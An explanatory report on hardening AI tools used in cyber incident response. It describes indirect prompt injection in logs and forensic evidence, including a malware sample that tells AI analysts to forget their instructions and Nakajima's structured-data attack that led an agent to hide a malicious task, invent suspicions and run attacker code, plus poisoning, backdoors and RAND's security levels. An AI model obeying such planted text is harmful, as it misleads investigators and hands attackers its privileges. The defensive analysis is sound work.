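# Securing AI tools used in cyber incident response against capable attackers

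## Why attackers target the AI tools that defenders use

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a cyberattack. In larger organisations, this is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor the networks and handle alerts. SOCs increasingly give part of this work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and can choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent might search a month of login records, examine a suspicious file or disconnect a laptop from the network.

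An intruder who can mislead the AI tool that sorts alerts may go unnoticed, and one who takes over a tool that can disconnect servers can use it to do damage. Defenders therefore need to harden these tools, which means reducing the ways into them and the damage an intruder can do once inside. How much hardening is enough depends on the threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, with what access and resources, and why. RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. An amateur could have carried out the earliest of the attacks described below.

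### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) divides incident handling into three stages: Detect, Respond and Recover. Lessons from all three feed back into preparation between incidents. NIST finalized this guidance in April 2025 (NIST, 2025).

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests AI agents on a simulated intrusion. A phishing email tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker logs in with it, moves on to other machines, opens sensitive data and tries to copy it out of the network.

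Traces of this turn up in the telemetry: the logs, alerts and measurements that defenders collect from their systems. A SIEM (security information and event management) program gathers logs from many systems and raises an alert, say because the employee's account has logged in from an unfamiliar country. Next comes alert triage, the decision whether an alert deserves an investigation. Most alerts are harmless, and an attack that triage dismisses may never get a second look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tackles this problem with *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026)

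AIDA is a group of AI agents in which one proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them based on the evidence.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, describes a hypothetical security operations centre (SOC) whose AI platform ranks alerts from accounts, computers, networks and cloud services. Over time, the organisation comes to trust the platform to suppress false alarms. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also gives intruders a reason to target the platform, since they would benefit if it suppressed real alerts about their activity.

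If triage doesn't rule out an alert, investigators analyse logs to work out which accounts and machines the attacker touched, and forensically examine the disk, memory and files of compromised computers. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using AI to combine alerts, logs and forensic traces into one explanation of the incident. If the attacker got in through a flaw in the organisation's own software, someone also has to review the code. AI tools can do this too, checking for weaknesses that simpler scanners miss.

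Containment means stopping the attacker from getting further. The agents in Barnes's simulator can isolate a machine, block an internet domain and reset a user's account. During recovery, AI can start rebuilding damaged systems and compare them with a known good state, though under the Australian guidance a person should first approve anything destructive or irreversible. An approval gate is a point where an agent must get a person's approval before acting.

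SOCs give AI some of these tasks more readily than others. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees liked language models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but most rejected them for detection and incident analysis. They were still keen to adopt the tools, and said competitive pressure left them little choice. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample may not represent the industry, and models improved considerably during the interview period. By July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was using AI to investigate a break-in by AI agents.

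### What makes the tools unusual targets

An incident response tool has to open attackers' files, which a payroll program has little reason to do. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes security logs as records of adversarial interaction. A web server's log, for instance, includes text that each visitor's software supplies, so an attacker can write into it without breaking into anything. Barnes makes the same point about phishing emails, which responders have to read to do their job.

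The tool also tends to hold high privileges. Security engineers normally apply least privilege, giving a user or program only the permissions its task requires, but isolating servers and resetting accounts require powerful permissions even under this rule. Tools that can only read data can also hold information that is dangerous in the wrong hands. In another of the Australian scenarios, a model takes in an organisation's system designs, account relationships and known weaknesses and works out how an attacker could combine them, which would also be useful to a real attacker.

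Barnes gave four leading models of late 2025 the power to act as agents in 40 simulated incidents each. All four identified the real threat when they acted. Depending on the model, they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. Three of the four checked trusted evidence about the target before fewer than half of their containment actions. Newer models have since replaced these, and Barnes did not compare them with human responders. Still, the results show that an agent can understand an attack correctly and do damage anyway.

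People then act on what the tool reports. Conventional SOC work suffers from false positives, harmless events that raise alarms. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that delegating work to a model would bring more false negatives, real attacks that nobody notices because an analyst relied on the model. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* gives a plausible reason for this reliance, which is that a clean summary is a relief to someone who has been scanning raw alerts under pressure.

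Time pressure matters more during an incident because the attacker may already control some of the machines that produce the logs, the accounts that staff use, or the systems on which the AI runs. A careful analyst would want to check the evidence against an independent source, but the intruder can keep moving through the network during the check. Defenders want automated tools because they are faster, but that speed also lets a tool's mistakes spread before anybody catches them.

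### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly adding a likely next token. When an analyst asks a model to summarise a log, the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the log all go into the same sequence. Labels may mark where the log begins and ends, but they are also tokens in that sequence, so the model may still follow a sentence in the log that is worded as an instruction.

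In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in data a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker never needs to interact with the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct the comparison with SQL injection, which many security professionals find natural.

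Prompt injection can be compared with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the structure of the command separately from the values that users supply, so that the database engine never interprets those values as commands. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to favour their instructions over text in the data, or by marking the data more clearly, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse".

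Injection success rates vary widely. In Barnes's simulator, crude attempts to override an agent's instructions succeeded in at most 7% of trials, but injections phrased in the language of the task succeeded in 15% to 25%. The Emerging Evaluations Project planted instructions in logs for an AI summariser and measured an attack success rate (the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated aim) of 16.1% over 2,250 runs. The rate averaged 60.4% with only ten log entries, one of them poisoned, but the attack hardly ever worked with a hundred entries. The test used five small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The effect of batch size is more worrying, because investigators deliberately narrow their searches, which leaves fewer entries to summarise.

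AI tools used in incident response also cannot take the simplest precaution, which is to discard any text that looks suspicious. A shopping assistant could do this with product pages, but in a SOC the suspicious text is evidence, and filtering it out may remove the only sign of the intrusion.

### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does harm only if the model can do something the attacker cannot. Computer scientists knew of this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at a company that rented out computer time.

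The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in a directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the company lost its billing information.

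Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy explains that the compiler went wrong because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority in this way. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a specific permission with each file, so that it could write a user's output only where that user could write.

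An AI agent in a SOC gets its authority from the defenders, but some of the text that shapes its decisions comes from the attacker. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. Under that assumption, giving a log summariser the power to isolate servers greatly changes the threat model, because the attacker could isolate them too, even if the quality of the summaries stays the same.

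### Four routes to a compromise

Feeding a tool misleading input is the easiest way to attack it, since the attacker needs no access to the tool itself. The input can make the tool dismiss a real attack or send investigators after a false lead. One form is indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in data the tool reads. An older form requires only knowing what the model treats as signs of harmless activity.

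Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to score files from malicious to benign. The security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered it, and the firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the model relied heavily on text found inside a file. Adding harmless text associated with a trusted program could outweigh everything malicious in the file, and the malware still ran. A known password-stealing tool went from a score of −852 to 999, where 1,000 was the most benign score. The method worked on all of the month's ten most prominent malware samples and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

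The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the bypass's success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. At either rate, an attacker needed little effort. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and released a patch on 21 July, but Skylight Cyber found the home edition still vulnerable that September. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy general solution because the weakness came from how such models learn. It recommended running older detection methods alongside them.

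Attackers can compromise an AI security tool before it reads any evidence by corrupting components that its developer obtains from others, which is called a supply-chain attack. These components include the model, software libraries and connections to outside services. Malicious code in a library can run with the tool's own permissions, which gives the attacker control. A tampered model might instead hide the attacker's activity. Xu and colleagues list poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger switches on. A model with a backdoor could perform well in every test but still overlook one group's malware.

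Denial of service means making a system unavailable. An attacker might flood a triage agent with alerts until it falls behind or exhausts its budget, and stay hidden while the backlog lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate lists scale, availability and cost among the pressures that can make AI unreliable. Barnes warns of a worse version, in which injected text provokes the agent into containing the wrong targets. If the agent isolates the wrong server, the defenders' own tool could stop the business from working.

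An attacker who steals an agent's credentials or takes over the console that administrators use to configure it does not need to deceive the model. The credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, let the attacker use the agent's access to other systems directly, while the console may let the attacker switch off detections or order containment. Either may also reveal what the defenders have found, which machines they suspect and when they intend to act.

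Intruders have long sought that last kind of knowledge by simpler means. Microsoft (2022) observed the extortion group Lapsus$ deleting victims' systems, which set off their crisis procedures, and then joining the crisis calls and internal chat channels. Microsoft judged that the group learned how much the victim knew and gained a place to make its demands. *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory by the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and five partner agencies, reports the same behavior in a different criminal group. According to the advisory's July 2025 version, members search victims' email, Slack and Microsoft Teams for discussion of the intrusion and frequently join response calls, sometimes under new identities backed by fake social media profiles. The agencies think the members are probably trying to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in.

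The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), reviewing attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups, found that highly effective organisations coordinated their response over separate channels that the attackers could not monitor. Microsoft advised having such a channel ready for several days' use and checking by sight or voice who was on each call. But if an AI assistant keeps case notes, draft reports and pending containment steps on the breached network, an intruder with the right account can read them even when responders talk over a separate channel.

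## RAND's grades of attacker and levels of protection

Defenders of an AI tool have to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most used scale for this, with five grades of attacker and five matching levels of protection. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. It wrote mainly for the companies that build the most advanced models, which have to worry about foreign spies copying their weights. RAND did not design the scale for SOC tools, so a hospital or a power company has to adapt it before using it.

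### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities, or OCs. Each describes an operation rather than a person or a country. A well-known criminal group is running an OC3 operation when it spends months attacking one bank, but an OC2 operation when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable.

| Grade | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Starting advantages | Examples |
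|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups attacking low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
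| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The state resources at OC4 and OC5 include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND put criminal syndicates and employees with a grudge together in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment. The employee has far less money and skill than the syndicate but starts inside the organisation.

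The experts also scored 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. In RAND's table, finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for OC3 and 5 for states. The method closest to the attacks on SOC tools is "prompt-triggered code execution", in which text given to a model makes the surrounding system run an attacker's code. It scores 2 for amateurs, 3 for OC2 and 4 for every grade above that. An amateur therefore has some chance, and a state has no clear advantage over a criminal gang. These scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed that anything specific to AI was very uncertain.

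### Five levels of protection

Each security level (SL) should stop attackers of the matching grade, and each includes everything in the levels below it. RAND is less confident about the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most of the highest-priority state operations.

At SL1, an organisation updates its software fairly often, applies least privilege, requires a second proof of identity at login and keeps backups. Much of this comes with modern commercial products. At SL2, the organisation applies good industry practice thoroughly and adds outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws, and qualified security staff who are always available. It also keeps model weights on servers rather than laptops and trains the model to withstand hostile inputs. RAND warns that SL2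 doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

At SL3, the organisation assumes that the attacker has some unexpected access or knowledge. It reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights and requires more than one person to approve sensitive steps. It holds suppliers to its own standard of security and frequently compares its systems with a known good configuration. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder who touches them. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights from the attacker.

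At SL4, the organisation stops trusting software or ordinary hardware at the most critical points. It isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave and to protect the monitoring logs. Confidential computing shields the weights even while a processor is working on them. RAND asks for four independent layers because a state may hold many zero-days at once.

SL5 requires eight layers of security, a completely isolated network and supervision of everyone who enters. Software and hardware must come from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

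The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL4 list is useful as a considered expert guess about how to defend against states, but tests have not shown that it guarantees protection.

### Protecting a running tool

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, as well as prompt injection that doesn't make code run. This narrow focus suited its purpose because someone who steals the weights of a powerful model needs little else to use it without restrictions, and the files are so large (terabytes, for the leading models) that a defender has a reasonable chance of noticing or slowing the theft.

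Theft may hardly matter for a SOC tool. If the tool runs on an open-weight model, there is nothing secret to steal, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a public model. The defenders instead need the tool to reach correct verdicts, take only actions they have authorised, and keep working during the attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* points out that altered weights can make a model's output wrong or even dangerous, and an attacker can alter them without stealing anything.

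Many of RAND's measures still help. Least privilege limits what a deceived agent can do, approval by several people can stop an unauthorised containment order, and comparison with a known good configuration can reveal that someone has replaced the model. Supplier checks and strong logins address two of the four routes to a compromise, the supply chain and stolen credentials. The scale mostly leaves out the other two, misleading input and denial of service. RAND's measures against hostile inputs, such as adversarial training and input detection, help somewhat with misleading input, but RAND chose them to prevent theft, and they weren't designed for a tool that has to read an attacker's text as evidence.

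Some of the strongest protections are useless or harmful in a SOC. Limiting how fast data can leave a server slows the theft of terabytes, but it doesn't block a false verdict that an alert is harmless, which can be a single word. SL4 also delays sensitive interactions so that people can review them, and an intruder can use that time to reach another machine. SL5 puts security before availability. RAND's example is a ban on connecting outside devices to an isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. An AI company can accept an outage to protect its weights, but an outage in a SOC might leave responders without their investigation tool when they need it.

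RAND later faced a similar problem when it extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). This know-how can leak in a short conversation, so limits built for huge files don't protect it. The paper keeps the five grades of attacker but defines a separate set of protection levels, and it notes that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. A SOC could likewise set one level for the secrecy of its case notes and a higher one for the power to isolate machines.

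RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* comes closer to protecting a running model. It proposes SL5 facilities that guard the secrecy and integrity of both the weights and the data passing through the model. The design uses data diodes, hardware links that let data flow in only one direction. It limits connectivity and requires software that stays fixed. A one-way link might suit a summariser, which could receive logs without having a route back to the machines that produced them, but an agent needs that route to isolate the machines.

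### A hospital summariser and a power company's agent

Legal duties can set a minimum, but otherwise a defender has to infer the grade from who would want to attack and what they could gain. RAND's definitions give a starting point for the following two cases but don't settle either.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise security alerts, and the model can read alerts but can't change anything. The most likely serious attacker is a criminal group that wants a ransom. Such a group is at OC2 if it attacks hospitals indiscriminately and at OC3 if it chooses this hospital and prepares for the attack. A disgruntled employee is also at OC3. The hospital should plan for OC3, because a group that has studied its tools is the one most likely to write log entries that fool the summariser. Indiscriminate attacks can also do a lot of damage, and RAND cites a report that the WannaCry ransomware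 infected 40% of health care organisations.

The hospital should therefore start from SL3 and adapt it. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can skip the measures that only prevent copying. It should keep strong logins for the administrators' console, supplier checks and regular comparison with a known good version. RAND's two independent layers could be the summariser and a set of ordinary detection rules, with the rules sending serious alerts to an analyst even if the summary omits them.

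The hospital also needs protections that SL3 doesn't supply. The summariser should not be able to close alerts, and analysts should be able to open the original. Staff should plant instructions in test logs to see whether the summariser follows them. These tests should include short batches, where the Emerging Evaluations Project's attack worked best. If the summariser fails, alerts should still arrive, without summaries. A hospital may not be able to afford everything in SL3, but preventing the summariser from closing alerts costs little and removes the worst outcome.

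A power company whose AI agent can isolate machines should plan for a higher grade of attacker, OC4, and in a war it might face OC5. RAND reports that US intelligence agencies believe several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. It concludes that the sector's requirements and resources don't reliably keep foreign states out.

SL4 would protect the computer on which the agent runs by allowing only approved programs, keeping logs that an intruder can't alter, and adding four independent layers of security. None of this stops the agent from acting on a false log sent by a machine that the attacker already controls. The company has to assume that an attacker will sometimes get the agent to isolate a machine, and set the agent's permissions to limit the damage. The agent could isolate an office laptop at once, because a mistake there is easy to reverse.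 For the computers that operators use to run the grid, a program outside the model should block the order unless two people approve it. The same program could cap the number of machines the agent isolates in an hour.

Availability matters more here than it does for the AI companies RAND considered. The agent needs a local copy of its model in case the attack cuts the internet connection, and staff need to be able to reconnect machines by hand. RAND thought SL5, the level that matches OC5 attackers, was unattainable, so the company can't count on reaching it. It can, however, practise running the grid with the agent switched off.

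### Towards a standard for the top level

Most work since 2024 has focused on the data centres that train and run advanced models. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group that is writing a technical plan and a standard. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders.

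The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of that standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. It contains 43 controls in ten families, written as an overlay, which is a set of adjustments to an existing catalogue of security controls, in this case NIST's SP 800-53. This early version is meant for preparation, so it concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which organisations have to plan years ahead. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the top level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

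The US government called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres in America's AI Action Plan, and NIST held a workshop on them in July 2026. The agenda included talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). A few days later, NIST published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), its analysis of threats and security gaps, with comments due by 25 September.

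A hospital would benefit from these standards only through a supplier that hosts its model in a better-protected data centre. Incident response is a weak point even there. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that the cost of idle computers makes containment decisions harder.

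### Whether money and staff still measure capability

RAND describes each grade in terms of people, time and money. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported a test that makes those figures much harder to use. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers two OpenAI models attacking Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence). Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete in April.

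The AI Security Institute designed the test in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers worked from a threat model and had the security design reviewed. Unlike the makers of most such exercises, they did not deliberately leave a way in. The aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit a path of their own, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

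GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the one unsuccessful run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Any true success rate above roughly 78% could plausibly produce 12 successes in 12 runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is clear.

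The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and no security team was watching. Defenders can make a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two exercises in which testers from the US cyber agency CISA broke into real organisations. Staff at a water facility quickly isolated the testers, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy is more like the government organisation, so the result doesn't show how the models would fare against a SOC that responds.

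Even so, the fastest run cost about a twentieth of the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, and the operation was plainly not amateur. RAND's grades still apply, because they compare an operation's capability with what a team of a given size could do, and the attacker doesn't have to employ that team. If a model does the work of ten professionals, the operation belongs at OC3 however little its owner paid. RAND had already warned against judging states by the price of an attack, because they reuse tools that they developed at great expense. AI extends the point to ordinary criminals, who can rent a capability that OpenAI paid to develop, so a defender can no longer infer an attacker's grade from its budget.

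Other tests support the same conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network until Booz Allen added cheap software around other models, which closed the gap. The choice of model was therefore a poor guide to capability as well. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved only 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rented model also can't supply legal cover, a bribed employee or access that a spy agency built up over decades, so the differences between OC3 and the two state grades should last longer than those between the lower grades.

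The change matters most for targets that used to be too small to deserve much effort. RAND places skilled groups at OC2 when they attack indiscriminately, which they have done partly because expert time was scarce. If a tailored intrusion requires little more than computing time, a criminal group can attempt one against every hospital on its list, including custom text to mislead each hospital's summariser. Safeguards on public models hinder this only as long as they work. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. A hospital that chose SL2 because it assumed nobody would bother to target it has good reason to do that first.

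## A forensic agent misled by evidence on a compromised computer

By mid-2025, malware authors had begun to write text for AI analysts. In early June, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded Windows malware, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The code contained a short English passage telling any AI that examined the file to forget its instructions and report finding no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the sample.

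The trick failed when researchers at Check Point, a security company, gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both models ignored the passage and carried on with the analysis. The malware looked half-finished, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it, and the researchers could only guess why the author had added the passage. They still expected more and better attempts. When defenders started to run suspicious files in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop code from affecting anything outside, malware authors responded with hundreds of ways to escape or evade them.

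In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Yusuke Nakajima showed what a better attempt could do. Nakajima works on incident response at the Japanese IT company NTT Data and presented the study at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026. The target was an AI agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to examine computers remotely.

### What the attacker controlled

Velociraptor consists of a server and many clients, small programs running on the computers an organisation wants to examine. Investigators send queries from the server, and the clients return information such as lists of files, running programs and network connections. One server may cover thousands of computers, and the clients typically run with elevated permissions.

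In Nakajima's set-up, an analyst typed a request in English, and a language model chose the queries, ran them through Velociraptor and wrote up the results. The model connected to Velociraptor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, because responders handle confidential data and sometimes have to work on isolated networks, where they can't use an outside AI service.

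The attacker in this threat model has broken into one Windows computer that runs the Velociraptor client. They can create ordinary records on the computer and wait for an investigator to collect them, but they have no access to the agent and never exchange messages with the model.

Someone who controls a computer can deceive investigators even if they use no AI. Velociraptor's developers warn that a client on a compromised machine may leave out evidence or report invented data, and that they can't fully prevent this. Prompt injection works even if the client is intact, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with a program that other security software may be guarding. It can also affect other computers. Velociraptor gives each client its own cryptographic key, which stops a compromised machine from forging another's results, but the agent has authority over all the machines, so an attacker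 who deceives it can get around this protection.

### Why JSON did not keep evidence and instructions apart

Windows can run a program at set times, using a record called a scheduled task. Intruders often create one to restart their malware after a reboot, so investigators routinely check scheduled tasks. Each task names a program and may include arguments, text that Windows passes to the program when it starts. Nakajima created a task with a name that resembled a Windows update and put the injected text in its arguments. When the agent asked for the computer's scheduled tasks, Velociraptor correctly returned this one with the rest.

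MCP delivers such results in JSON, a text format that uses brackets, quotation marks and labels to show where each piece of data begins and ends. An ordinary program reads JSON by fixed rules. If the data contains a quotation mark, the sending program marks it as part of the data, so the receiving program doesn't mistake it for the end of the data. This is why, according to the Black Hat conference abstract *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), people had considered structured data resistant to prompt injection.

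A language model doesn't apply those rules, because it processes brackets and quotation marks as tokens like any others. The text in the scheduled task began with the punctuation that normally closes one result and opens another, followed by an instruction written as if it came from an administrator. The evidence therefore seemed to end partway through the task, and the instruction looked like a separate message.

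Nakajima calls this "boundary perturbation of structured data" and describes its effect as a parsing error. But conventional software could parse the JSON correctly, keeping the attacker's text inside its field, and the model could still misread it. An early version of one public program for connecting models to Velociraptor, which uithub reproduces, turns the whole list of tasks, including their arguments, into a single string before passing it to the model. Nakajima doesn't name the connecting program used in the experiments.

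It isn't clear how much the punctuation contributed. The study reports no trials of the same instruction without the brackets, and an apparent order from an administrator might have been enough to mislead some models.

The attack also worked from outside the compromised computer. In a second scenario, the analyst asked the agent to look for suspicious network connections. The agent looked up a web server that the attacker controlled, and the server's reply contained the injected text in a header, a part that browsers don't normally display. Attackers can also put such text in network and cloud logs.

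### Three outcomes

Nakajima divides the results into "hide", "mislead" and "exploit".

The injected text told the agent to disregard the task data and report that the scan had found no threat. The malicious task was in the data that the model received, but the agent never told the analyst about it. If the analyst closes the case, the intruder keeps a way back in. The attack depends on the analyst reading only the agent's answer. Anyone who opened the original record would probably be suspicious at once, because there is no reason for a genuine update task to contain a paragraph of English.

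In the second demonstration, the text named the scheduled task that keeps Microsoft's Edge browser up to date, and the agent reported this harmless task as suspicious and made up reasons. Nakajima expects such a report to send investigators after a false lead or make them end the investigation too early. The choice of task could make this worse because Edge comes with Windows. Investigators who searched other computers for the same "malware" would find it on one after another and might conclude that the intruder had compromised them all.

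The third outcome does the most damage because the attacker can use the agent's privileges. The scheduled task contained an instruction that was not obviously dangerous, which was to open a note on the compromised computer as part of the investigation. The model then received further instructions in the results of its own steps. Nakajima found that keeping the instructions within the subject of forensics helped to avoid the model's safety filters, while the model was more likely to detect an injection when asked to run a program directly.

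The agent then used Velociraptor to start the attacker's program on the Windows computer, which gave the attacker remote control with Velociraptor's elevated privileges. In another demonstration, the agent listed the computers connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux and ran a program there too. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. In a further demonstration, the agent misused a Velociraptor feature that sends data to OpenAI for analysis, and sent sensitive data to a service the attacker controlled.

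Academic researchers later obtained similar results in criminal forensics, where investigators examine a seized device. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, 2026) planted text on a device and used it to change an AI tool's reported conclusion, write a file to the analyst's workstation and make the tool connect to the internet. The internet connection could warn a suspect that the police have started to read the device. The researchers say the attacks work only under specific circumstances, but the attacks required nothing except the planted text.

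Breitinger and colleagues also note that people tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, so a false answer only has to be convincing enough for the examiner to accept it without a close look. The researchers therefore count an attack as successful unless the model gives a warning specific enough to point the examiner to the error.

### How often the agent hid the evidence

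Nakajima tested the hiding attack on four models, using the scheduled task and four prompts for checking it. Prompt A listed the review steps and required an answer in a fixed JSON format. Prompt B requested a concise evaluation, prompt C a brief review, and prompt D, worded casually, a quick look and a one-sentence impression. Each combination of model and prompt had 50 trials, for a total of 800. The table gives the attack success rates.

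| Prompt | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed JSON form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| C: brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| D: casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

In the most striking case, Qwen3-235B, the attack never worked when the analyst used prompt A but failed only once in 150 trials with the other three prompts. An organisation that tested this model with one careful prompt could conclude that it was safe, but an analyst in a hurry might then type something like prompt D.

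Nakajima's summary gives prompt A a success rate of about 0% across all models, but gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, hid the evidence in 6 of its 50 trials. A 12% chance of escaping notice is useful to an intruder, who loses little by trying. With each of the other three models, the prompt failed in all 50 trials, but that doesn't rule out a true success rate of a few per cent.

The model had to fill in a fixed form with a verdict, a confidence score, reasons, signs of compromise and a list of notable tasks. The form probably helped because the injected text asked for a stock sentence, and the form had no place for one. Nakajima says these constraints and the fixed objective made it harder to change the answer or divert the agent.

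But prompt A differed from the others in more than its format. It told the model to look for elevated privileges, odd file locations and malware that survives a reboot. Its sample form was also filled in with a suspicious verdict, and one of the sample reasons was an unusual file path. A model that tended to copy the sample would resist this attack for the wrong reason, and might also raise false alarms about clean computers. The study reports no test on a clean computer, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the format. The attack's success rate also didn't rise steadily as the prompts became more casual. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 34% with prompt C to 0% with prompt D.

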